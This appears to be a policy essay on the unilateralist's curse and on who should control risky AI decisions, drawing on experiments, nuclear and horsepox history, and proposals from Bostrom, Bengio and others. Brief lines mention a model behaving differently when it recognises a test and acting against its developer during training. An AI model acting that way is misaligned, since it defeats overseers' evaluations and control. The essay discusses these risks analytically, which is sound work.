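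Both studies concern related problems, but in *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse itself. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios in which any one person could cause a risky event. In others, members of the public played games for money. As in the theoretical model, everyone who could cause the event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

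Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt the game from the fifth experiment as a computer simulation. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens B if even one player chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player privately receives a hint that points to one of the boxes and has a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. Without consulting the others, each player must decide in advance how reliable a hint for B has to be before they would act on it. The players all win or lose together.

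Each player should demand a more reliable hint in a larger group, as with the developers' thresholds. The table shows the approximate average thresholds that Baldava fitted to the experimental data and the thresholds rational players would use in equilibrium.

| Group and prize | Reliability people demand | Reliability they should demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 1 cent | 76% | 75% |
| 50 players, 1 cent | 77% | 97% |
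| 3 players, 1 dollar | 80% | 75% |
| 50 players, 1 dollar | 81% | 97% |

People in this game are careful, but about equally so whether two or 49 others can act. Their threshold happens to be nearly right for a group of three with a one-cent prize, but it is far too low for a group of fifty. If all fifty used a threshold of 77%, somebody would wrongly impose box B in about 94% of the rounds where the prize was in box A, compared with about 6% at the equilibrium threshold.

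Lewis and colleagues attribute the behaviour to two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event that, on their own information, looks only slightly better than the alternative, without allowing for what others may know. They also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. The second reduces the excess when only a few people can act and they know that the stakes are high. Baldava's figures fit this explanation. A larger prize should not change a rational player's behaviour, since the best threshold depends only on probabilities, but it makes people more cautious. In a group of three they become slightly too cautious, while in a group of fifty they are still far too ready to act.

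This is moderately reassuring about frontier developers, because there are few of them and they know the stakes are high. It is less reassuring about capabilities that thousands of people have, where the right threshold is extreme and no single person feels responsible. According to Baldava, Lewis and colleagues suggest limiting how many people can impose the event as one remedy. That works without anyone becoming more rational, but it leaves open who should keep the ability.

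These experiments are better evidence about people than about companies. An AI researcher who answers a question about a hypothetical release does not have investors, a launch date or colleagues who have worked on the model for a year. The researcher also decides alone, whereas a company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and perhaps a board, any of whom might block or advance it. The experiments also gave all participants the same goal, but rival companies may have different goals.

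Companies might do better than individuals, as the firms in federal auctions did. But those firms bid for oil fields repeatedly and find out each time how much oil there was. An AI developer may learn what harm followed if it publishes a model's weights, but if it holds back, it never learns what publication would have done. It therefore has far fewer chances to discover that its estimates run high.

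### Physicists, microbiologists and the hydrogen bomb

Physicists came close to a real test of the curse in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might make enormously powerful bombs possible. In January 1939 he heard that scientists in Europe had discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

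By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. He was very nearly following the principle of conformity, which was first published under that name 77 years later. Meanwhile Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, the only other one doing such experiments, had also found the neutrons and published the result. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a proposal. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion.

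Joliot's group refused and continued to publish. The French physicists thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and Joliot believed in openness among scientists. These are honest differences of judgement, as in the model. But the group also feared that others would publish first and take the credit, and with it the money for developing nuclear power. And they did not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly one that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. Their decision to publish was therefore partly due to rivalry and distrust, not just the random error in the model.

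The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only a year later, but it was still worthwhile. In 1940 they withheld, among other results, the findings that a reactor can produce plutonium and that isolating enough uranium-235 for a bomb was feasible. Weart traces the Nagasaki bomb to the first finding and the Hiroshima bomb to the second.

Bostrom and colleagues use a different example from the same months, saying that the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat unilaterally started the British bomb project. Rotblat realised early in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Britain needed to know and told his colleagues. But this account gives Rotblat too much of the responsibility. Szilard had already persuaded the British government to keep a patent on chain reactions secret, and the British committee that studied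 whether a bomb was feasible grew out of a March 1940 memorandum by two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls.

Rotblat better illustrates how much can depend on one mistaken belief. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he began work on the bomb only so that Hitler could not use one without fear of retaliation. Soon after he reached Los Alamos in 1944, he saw how enormous the effort was and realised that Germany was unlikely to manage it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned, though he could not undo the work he had already contributed. Most of his colleagues stayed, some because they wanted to see whether their calculations would work in practice.

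In the late 1970s, the few governments that knew how a hydrogen bomb works had all decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American political monthly, thought that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without public scrutiny. Although the editors wanted the public to have a say over nuclear weapons, they decided by themselves to publish the mechanism, which a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, had pieced together for them from public sources. In 1979 the Department of Energy won a temporary injunction against the magazine, but this could not protect the secret because other publishers could also reveal it. After others independently published such information, the government dropped the case during the appeal, and the magazine printed its article.

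Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether Rotblat or *The Progressive* did harm. They are more confident that Thomas Austin did. Austin, a landowner, imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The microbiologists' pause on recombinant DNA research, which lasted until the Asilomar conference, is the main example of restraint that held. They agreed to it by consensus, without a formal vote. They had asked each other to wait for a meeting where they would settle the rules, a much smaller request than Szilard's, whose pact had no end in sight while a war was coming. The pause shows that scientists can voluntarily lift the curse for some months. Whether commercial rivals could do so for years is a harder question,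 and the case provides little evidence on it.

### Horsepox

In the best-known modern example of the curse, the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta in Canada built the horsepox virus in 2016 from pieces of DNA, which they had ordered from a commercial firm for about $100,000. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories officially hold smallpox samples, but Lentzos (2018) points out in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* that the team's method would work equally well for smallpox. Evans belonged to the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, yet the committee learned of the experiment only once it was complete, according to Inglesby (2018) in *Horsepox and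 the need for a new norm*. Another committee member, Drew Endy, called the experiment "a unilateral act" in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018).

In *Horsepox synthesis*, the biotechnology researcher Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the curse. He imagined 100 scientists who each consider in good faith whether making horsepox would benefit humanity. If each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding in favour, and their errors were independent, the chance that somebody went ahead would be 63%.

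Several safeguards could have caught the experiment, and none did. The American rules on dangerous biological research covered only US government-funded research on listed pathogens. Horsepox was not on the list, and a private company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, had paid for the work. Lentzos adds that the rules leave decisions mostly to individual researchers.

The curse arose again at publication, when two leading journals turned the paper down but *PLOS One* accepted it. Six or seven members of the journal's special review committee discussed it by email for a couple of weeks without asking outside security experts, and the chair, a fellow poxvirus researcher, knew Evans well. Inglesby observes that any number of journals may refuse a paper over security concerns, but only one has to accept it for it to be published. He wants the review to take place before the experiment is funded or begins.

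Yet the case does not fit the model neatly, because commercial considerations shaped the choice, whatever Evans believed about the common good. Evans and his colleagues wrote that the only known natural sample of horsepox was unavailable, but NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one and would have supplied it for research. Evans had known this since 2014 but worried that some forgotten restriction might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine based on it. A successful vaccine could also have earned the company a government voucher worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans said "someone had to bite the bullet and do this" and that he would not profit personally from the vaccine.

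The head of Tonix said he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus had he known that a natural sample was available. So the simplest remedy for the curse, sharing information beforehand, might have been enough, without anyone having to be outvoted. Inglesby makes a similar point about openness when researchers design an experiment.

Experts also disagree about whether the publication was harmful. The committee's chair considered the technical advance minor, but Endy said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that making such viruses would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. The precedent the paper set may have mattered more than the method it described. Koblentz (2020) remarked in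 *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox.

Lentzos draws a stronger conclusion than the curse supports. She rejects weighing risks against benefits for such research and would require the scientists, funders and publishers to prove that it is safe. That would prevent another horsepox paper. But most research can't be proven harmless, and a rule that stops anything with an unresolved doubt, like a unanimity rule, would block good steps along with bad ones. Her other proposal, that decisions should be collective and open, follows more directly from the curse.

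### Whether unilateral action has mostly done good

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may count against their principle of conformity. It is not at all clear that the world would be better off if people had always followed it, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record showing that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most of the others with access presumably thought a leak would do harm, so Ellsberg would not have leaked the papers if he had imagined a vote among them.

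*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, turns this concession into an objection. It lists further people who did great good by acting against the prevailing view, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that anyone who wants to act alone already has to overcome the wish to conform, loyalty to friends, punishment, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. A principle of conformity would add another obstacle. The post accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but argues that people in those fields already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

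Several of these heroes are poor evidence about the curse, because the model assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, and Tubman and the slaveholders did not. A commenter on the post makes the same point about the Pentagon Papers, since many of the people who could have leaked them had taken part in what they revealed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest another way to save their principle, which is to include more people in Ellsberg's imagined vote, since many outsiders might have favoured the leak. This is reasonable, but it makes the principle depend heavily on who gets to vote, and someone who badly wants to act can usually think of a group of voters that would agree.

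A second reply is that people may remember the unilateral acts that succeeded and forget those that failed, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. But if the successes were extreme enough, they could outweigh a larger number of failures, and acting alone would have been good on balance.

Bostrom and colleagues have a better answer, based on the obstacles that the objection lists. Where authority and custom already hold people back too much, the curse pushes in the opposite direction and may bring a society closer to the right amount of independent action. The curse would still be a bias, but a useful one in that case. They suspect that this was truer before the Enlightenment, when scholars deferred to the Church, than it is now, when scientists win prizes for being original and first. AI companies have a similar incentive, since they gain customers and investors by releasing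 new models. But some people are still held back, such as a junior employee who has good reason to be afraid of reporting a danger.

One commenter on the post argues that the curse is "good until it suddenly isn't", because some new inventions could have irreversible effects, either ending human history or securing it. In this commenter's view, earlier inventors mostly affected when a technology arrived, since someone else would have built the machine gun a little later. Another commenter replies that every age has believed this about itself, and that innovation hasn't produced really bad outcomes for humanity so far. But nobody would be left to record a step that ended humanity, so the lack of one in the historical record is weak evidence that such steps are rare.

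The historical cases count most against the claim that people in dangerous fields already understand the dangers. In early 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot were among the world's best-informed people on fission, and all three thought a bomb unlikely. The *PLOS One* committee was expert in poxviruses but brought in no security experts.

The objection is stronger as a warning against discouraging dissent. Another commenter describes a population in which 90% take their view of a subject from the same guru. The few people who disagree may then have the only independent evidence. If the principle of conformity discouraged them from speaking, the group would lose the information that makes its judgement better than an individual's. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Bostrom and colleagues also ask people to defer only in their actions, but people who know they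 will have to comply may stop bothering to disagree.

### Where the curse matters most

History therefore cannot show whether acting alone is good or bad in general, and it is more useful to ask where the curse does most damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that societies often manage the problem without anyone having heard of it. Suppose a researcher who screens molecules by computer finds one that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even though many others are screening molecules too and the curse therefore suggests caution, because drug development has many later stages meant to find side effects. These stages work like the successive levels in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, so an optimist at the first level does little harm. Markets likewise benefit from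 entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

Armstrong names three kinds of situation in which such protection tends to be missing. One is *tail risk*, a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. These disasters are so rare that institutions don't learn from them. His example is research that alters flu viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous. When outsiders challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Such reviews work for ordinary laboratory hazards, but nobody had designed them for a pandemic. Data on tail risks is also scarce, so people's estimates depend on their theories and differ widely, which makes the curse worse.

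Armstrong's second case is under-regulated areas. When companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, governments had no effective way to detect or control pollution, so nothing protected the public from the designers' misjudgement. He concludes that designers in that position should take much more care than those whose products a regulator will check. His third case is new technologies, because governments seldom regulate them in advance. A small firm's harmful product can usually be dealt with afterwards, but a company such as Google or Microsoft can give an innovation to so many people at once that a popular but harmful one may be impossible to withdraw.

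In 2016 Armstrong gave future AI, not the AI of the time, as an example of all three together. Ten years later, the test gives different results for different steps that developers can take. A new feature in a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers resembles the malaria molecule, since the company can watch how people use it and withdraw it. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can break into computer networks, there is no later stage at which anyone could catch the mistake. An internal training run does have later stages, but they come too late if the model begins to act against its developer during training.

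## The case for control by experts or a single authority

One way to reduce the risk from irreversible steps is to let fewer actors take them. In the five-developer example, putting one fixed developer in charge cut the chance of a harmful publication from 57.8% to 15.9%, even though that developer's judgement was no better than the others'. Supporters of *concentrated control*, in which one body or a few bodies decide and prevent others from acting, hope to reduce the risk further by giving the decision to experts.

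Fewer capable actors also means fewer malicious ones, whom the model of the curse leaves out. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. If the rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of at least one such person would be 0.1% among 1,000 people, 63% among a million and almost 100% among ten million. Taking away the ability to cause mass destruction would restrain that person, but sharing evidence or holding a vote would not.

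The decisions are also technical. The safety of a training run may depend on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and a specialist body can rerun the tests, which most voters and legislators can't do. This advantage applies only to questions of fact, since knowing how likely a disaster is doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking.

Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. Bostrom imagines a physicist like Szilard who discovers an easy way to make a bomb. Few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless he explains why he is worried, but explaining it spreads the idea. A small body that already holds the secret can discuss it without telling anyone new.

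Finally, a single authority can order a halt immediately, whereas competitors have to negotiate one. American companies might hesitate to negotiate, because agreeing to hold back products can look like collusion. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter them from cooperating on safety.

Proposals for concentrated control differ in who would decide and how they would stop everyone else.

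| Design | Who decides | Who loses the ability to act | What stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing and global governance | States, under a world body or a dominant power | Anyone preparing mass destruction, and states that would let them | Constant surveillance, and pressure on states |
| Non-proliferation | Governments of the leading AI powers | Terrorists and hostile smaller states | Control of chips, guarded weights, checks on customers |
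| One international project | Its member states | Every other developer of advanced AI | A worldwide ban on rival projects |
| Licensing | A regulator | Developers without a licence | Penalties, and control of computing power |
| A network of public-interest laboratories | Independent laboratories under multilateral rules | Outsiders, but only from the network's own research | Secrecy |

### Policing a vulnerable world

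Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

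- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

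His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists it dismissed would work out why. Someone who opposed the ban might then publish the secret, believing this would do more good than harm, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. After that, governments could prevent attacks only by watching everyone with access to these ordinary materials.

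The solution depends on who can cause the destruction. If individuals can, states need *preventive policing* good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious recordings to an officer, who can dispatch the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. If states are the danger, for instance because a new weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, monitoring citizens does little good, and the world needs *global governance* that can make states cooperate. Some technologies would require both. For example, if one malicious user could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor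 its citizens would endanger everyone.

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would achieve much. Halving their number might cut the risk from individuals by only 5% or 10%. A new technology might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, and for many technologies in that range, half as many attackers would still be enough to cause a catastrophe. He also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning before building a surveillance system, which would take years. A blogger might work out how to turn a newly published result into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to respond. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but accepts that its existence alone would make oppression more likely.

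He doesn't recommend any of this outright. He calls the hypothesis an open question, says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and doesn't say whether surveillance and global governance would be good overall. The strength of the case for building them is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned of the downsides of relying too much on governance.

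Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. A frontier developer does something similar when it keeps a model's weights private and sells access to the model on its own computers. Even if the hypothesis is true, universal surveillance would be excessive for a technology that is still available only through a few suppliers.

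### Chips, projects and licences

Only a few organisations control access to advanced AI for now, because training it takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. The non-proliferation proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rely on this. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced chips somewhat as they treat the material for nuclear bombs. Exporters would need licences, officials would track the chips, and the chips could report their location or stop working in unauthorised locations. Developers would protect their weights against spies and disloyal staff, build safeguards into their models, and check the identity of customers who wanted dangerous abilities.

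The nuclear record is fairly encouraging. Bostrom notes that 73 years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties, and that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. But model weights are much easier to copy than plutonium is to make. Controlling chips can limit who trains a frontier model, yet once its weights are public, people need far fewer chips to run it. The plan also mostly targets terrorists and hostile smaller states. It leaves the United States and China, and the companies they permit, able to take the risky steps that prompted the argument for control.

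A single international project would exclude far more actors. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits among themselves and ban all other advanced AI projects, while allowing narrower systems. This would almost eliminate the unilateralist's curse if the ban held, but the proposal doesn't address how to enforce the ban or get states to accept it.

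The United States proposed something comparable in the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activity, inspected every country and punished violations, with no state able to veto the penalties. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. An AI project would face the same difficulty, since the country in the lead has the most to give up and the others have little reason to trust it in the meantime.

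Licensing is more modest, because companies could keep building AI but would need permission for the riskiest systems. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley describes a similar proposal from a group of Chinese and Western scientists in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The scientists want developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, both during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross certain red lines. A developer that couldn't show this would have to stop, whereas under the White House accord its own board decides whether to stop.

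In the five-developer example, a licence adds a second approval. If the regulator is as accurate as a single developer, errs independently, and makes one judgement that binds all five, the chance that the harmful model is released falls from 57.8% to 9.2%, because the regulator must also be wrong. If it judges each application afresh, the chance is 12%, because it has more opportunities to approve the model by mistake. However, a single binding judgement would block a good release about 16% of the time, which would almost never happen if any developer could publish without a licence.

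Licensing stops only developers whom the regulator can find and punish. A state could require data centres to report very large training runs, but this would miss a model trained abroad or one that needed less computing power than the rules assumed. The regulator would also choose who holds the most powerful systems. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, warns that if only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous AI, the people who control those laboratories could themselves become a threat to democracy.

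### Several laboratories instead of one

Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposes a network of laboratories in several democracies. They would be nonprofit and independent of governments, though governments would provide most of the money. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems with harmful goals, whether or not a person gave them those goals. An umbrella organisation would set rules and safety standards for all the laboratories, and might pool their computing power and some of their funding. The rules would forbid using the laboratories' AI for military or economic dominance.

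The laboratories would share discoveries with each other but keep their defensive methods and any advances in AI capabilities secret, so that an attacker could not design around them. They could pass safe applications, such as medical ones, to universities and companies, and share some safety methods with every country. The umbrella organisation would work with a globally representative body, which Bengio hopes would keep the richest countries from controlling everything.

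Bengio wants several laboratories so that there is no single point of failure. If one of them accidentally created a rogue AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of comparable power. But having more laboratories also makes a rogue AI more likely. If each of five laboratories had an independent 5% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one of them did would be 22.6%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory. If nothing could contain the single laboratory's rogue AI, five would be safer only if the remaining laboratories could contain one in more than about 78% of cases. And because the laboratories share their methods, a flaw in one training method might produce rogue AIs in all of them at once, leaving no other laboratory to contain them.

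The network is therefore a good arrangement only if defence usually succeeds against a system of about equal strength, and nobody has tested this with rogue AIs more capable than people. The network also wouldn't prevent companies or other governments from building dangerous systems. Bengio wants regulation to do that and offers the laboratories as a "Plan B" for when regulation fails, so the proposal can only supplement the other designs.

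### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic has run a small version of expert gatekeeping since 7 April 2026, when it started Project Glasswing. The project gave selected defenders a head start on attackers with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. About 50 organisations had access at first. The Next Web reports that Anthropic described them as the most systemically important cyber defenders. Ridge Security lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic later added 150 organisations, which are in more than 15 countries according to Cyber Magazine (2026).

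Anthropic chose the partners itself. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that in October it replaced the project's invitations with three tiers of access for which security professionals can apply. Higher tiers have fewer restrictions on the models but stricter identity checks and security requirements. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, while penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) is open only to organisations, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Everyone else gets models that block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic enforces these limits by keeping the weights private, so it can exclude people from Mythos but not from other companies' models.

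The project has found far more flaws than have been fixed. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the *maintainers*, the people who look after the affected open-source software, and had not yet reported another 193.

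Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard for the same date, with 629 flaws fixed out of 5,087 reported. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, explains that the figures differ because VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The share fixed is about 4% by VulnCheck's count and about 12% by Anthropic's.

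The two counts also show different trends. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's figure rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. In May, Anthropic's figure was 97 fixes out of 1,596 reports, according to a post on Openwall (2026), so by its count the share fixed has doubled while the number of reports has tripled. Anthropic's measure is probably closer to what matters for security, since a fix protects users even if the maintainer never replies. But on either measure, nearly 90% or more of the reported flaws had no known fix.

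Human checking is the main bottleneck. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real, but nobody knows whether that rate holds for the rest. Anthropic now also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the work to people who are often short of time. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. The flaws may also be less serious than Claude rates them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

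Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's reviews, also blames delay for a jump in duplicate findings from two to about 1,670, arguing that other researchers find flaws while Anthropic is holding them. Some researchers did, since maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the duplicates repeated Anthropic's own earlier findings, so the jump is weaker evidence than Garrity suggests that others are finding the same flaws.

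The ledger also leaves out the flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Such fixes were a large part of Glasswing's purpose, though outsiders can't count them. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and so has some interest in a harsh verdict. But Anthropic (2026) itself conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

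It is harder to tell whether the restriction kept a dangerous ability from attackers. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, but nobody can observe how many would have been attacked if everyone had received Mythos in April. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, the restriction achieved little. He also objects that Anthropic withheld details and in effect told outsiders "trust us". The company has since published much more data, which made VulnCheck's criticism possible.

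Defenders of gatekeeping can fairly reply that slow repairs are a reason to keep attackers out longer. If access had been open in April, criminals would have been searching the same software while almost everything was still unpatched. But a gatekeeper can only provide more time for repairs, and most of these depended on maintainers who had no say in who got access or how fast the reports arrived.

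### Rival governments

A national authority, like a national law, removes the unilateralist's curse only within its own country. The curse remains among governments, which also want to beat each other. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such a race could end with the other side winning, a war, or humanity losing control of the AI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American project might provoke it to race.

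Supporters can answer that a few governments can reach an agreement more easily than many companies can, and that only governments can make companies keep it. Two independent deciders take the harmful step 29.2% of the time, about half as often as five. But the agreement would be hard to verify because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI can't easily be counted the way planes or missiles can.

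Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also oppose an American crash programme and rely partly on deterrence. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack, and fear of sabotage would hold every state back. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, deterrence changes the rule from one where either of two states can act alone to one where either can block the other. The harmful step then goes ahead only 2.5% of the time, but a good one is blocked 29.2% of the time. These figures overstate how well deterrence would work, because the saboteur has to detect the project in time and the target may respond with force.

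### Uncorrected errors and theft

If a single authority is wrong, it has no competitors to expose the mistake. Bostrom warns that a world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Bengio similarly argues that dictators settle on one interpretation of events and act on it too confidently.

A single authority could still use several judges, for example by asking five experts for independent estimates and acting only if three agreed. But experts who studied in the same departments and use the same tests tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote then loses most of its advantage. Shared incentives can be worse than shared training. If all five experts depend on the industry for their careers and so overrate publication by 1, each approves the harmful step half of the time, and so does the majority. Adding more experts with the same bias would not change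 this. Officials who expect blame for disasters but no credit for benefits would instead tend to block good steps.

Supporters of expert control therefore need rules for choosing the experts as well as for how they vote. They can recruit people who use different methods, forbid them to hold shares in the companies they judge, and publish the experts' reasoning when it doesn't have to stay secret. Such rules reduce financial conflicts of interest more easily than they reduce a shared outlook, because almost everyone who understands frontier models well has chosen to spend years working on them.

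A single project would put everything worth stealing in one place, but the usual reply is that one site is easier to guard than five. If thieves had a 10% chance of succeeding at each of five laboratories, they would have a 41% chance of succeeding at one or more. A single project would then be safer unless its greater value to spies raised its risk above 41%. Soviet spies did get into the Manhattan Project, despite its secrecy, but Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union would have built its bomb within another year or two without them. Even with the spies' help, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished model and would need only enough chips to run it.

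## The case for philanthropic and mission-bound control

Under *philanthropic control*, foundations, large donors, or nonprofit boards and trusts bound to a mission steer decisions. Its supporters think public authorities and companies are bad at guarding against a disaster that may be years away or may never come. The experts in a public authority answer to the government that appoints them, which has to win the next election, and companies have to satisfy investors. A foundation has no voters or customers to please, so it can fund neglected work early and keep funding it. A board bound to a mission can refuse a profitable release without failing in its duty.

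The early history of AI safety research supports the claim about neglected work. By the mid-2010s, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was funding such research. So was Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The British government didn't create its £100 million AI safety taskforce until 2023.

Donors also tried to influence developers directly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, and the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through that partnership than through the research its money paid for.

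### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company to raise money from investors but left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The directors' duty was to the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on who ran the company.

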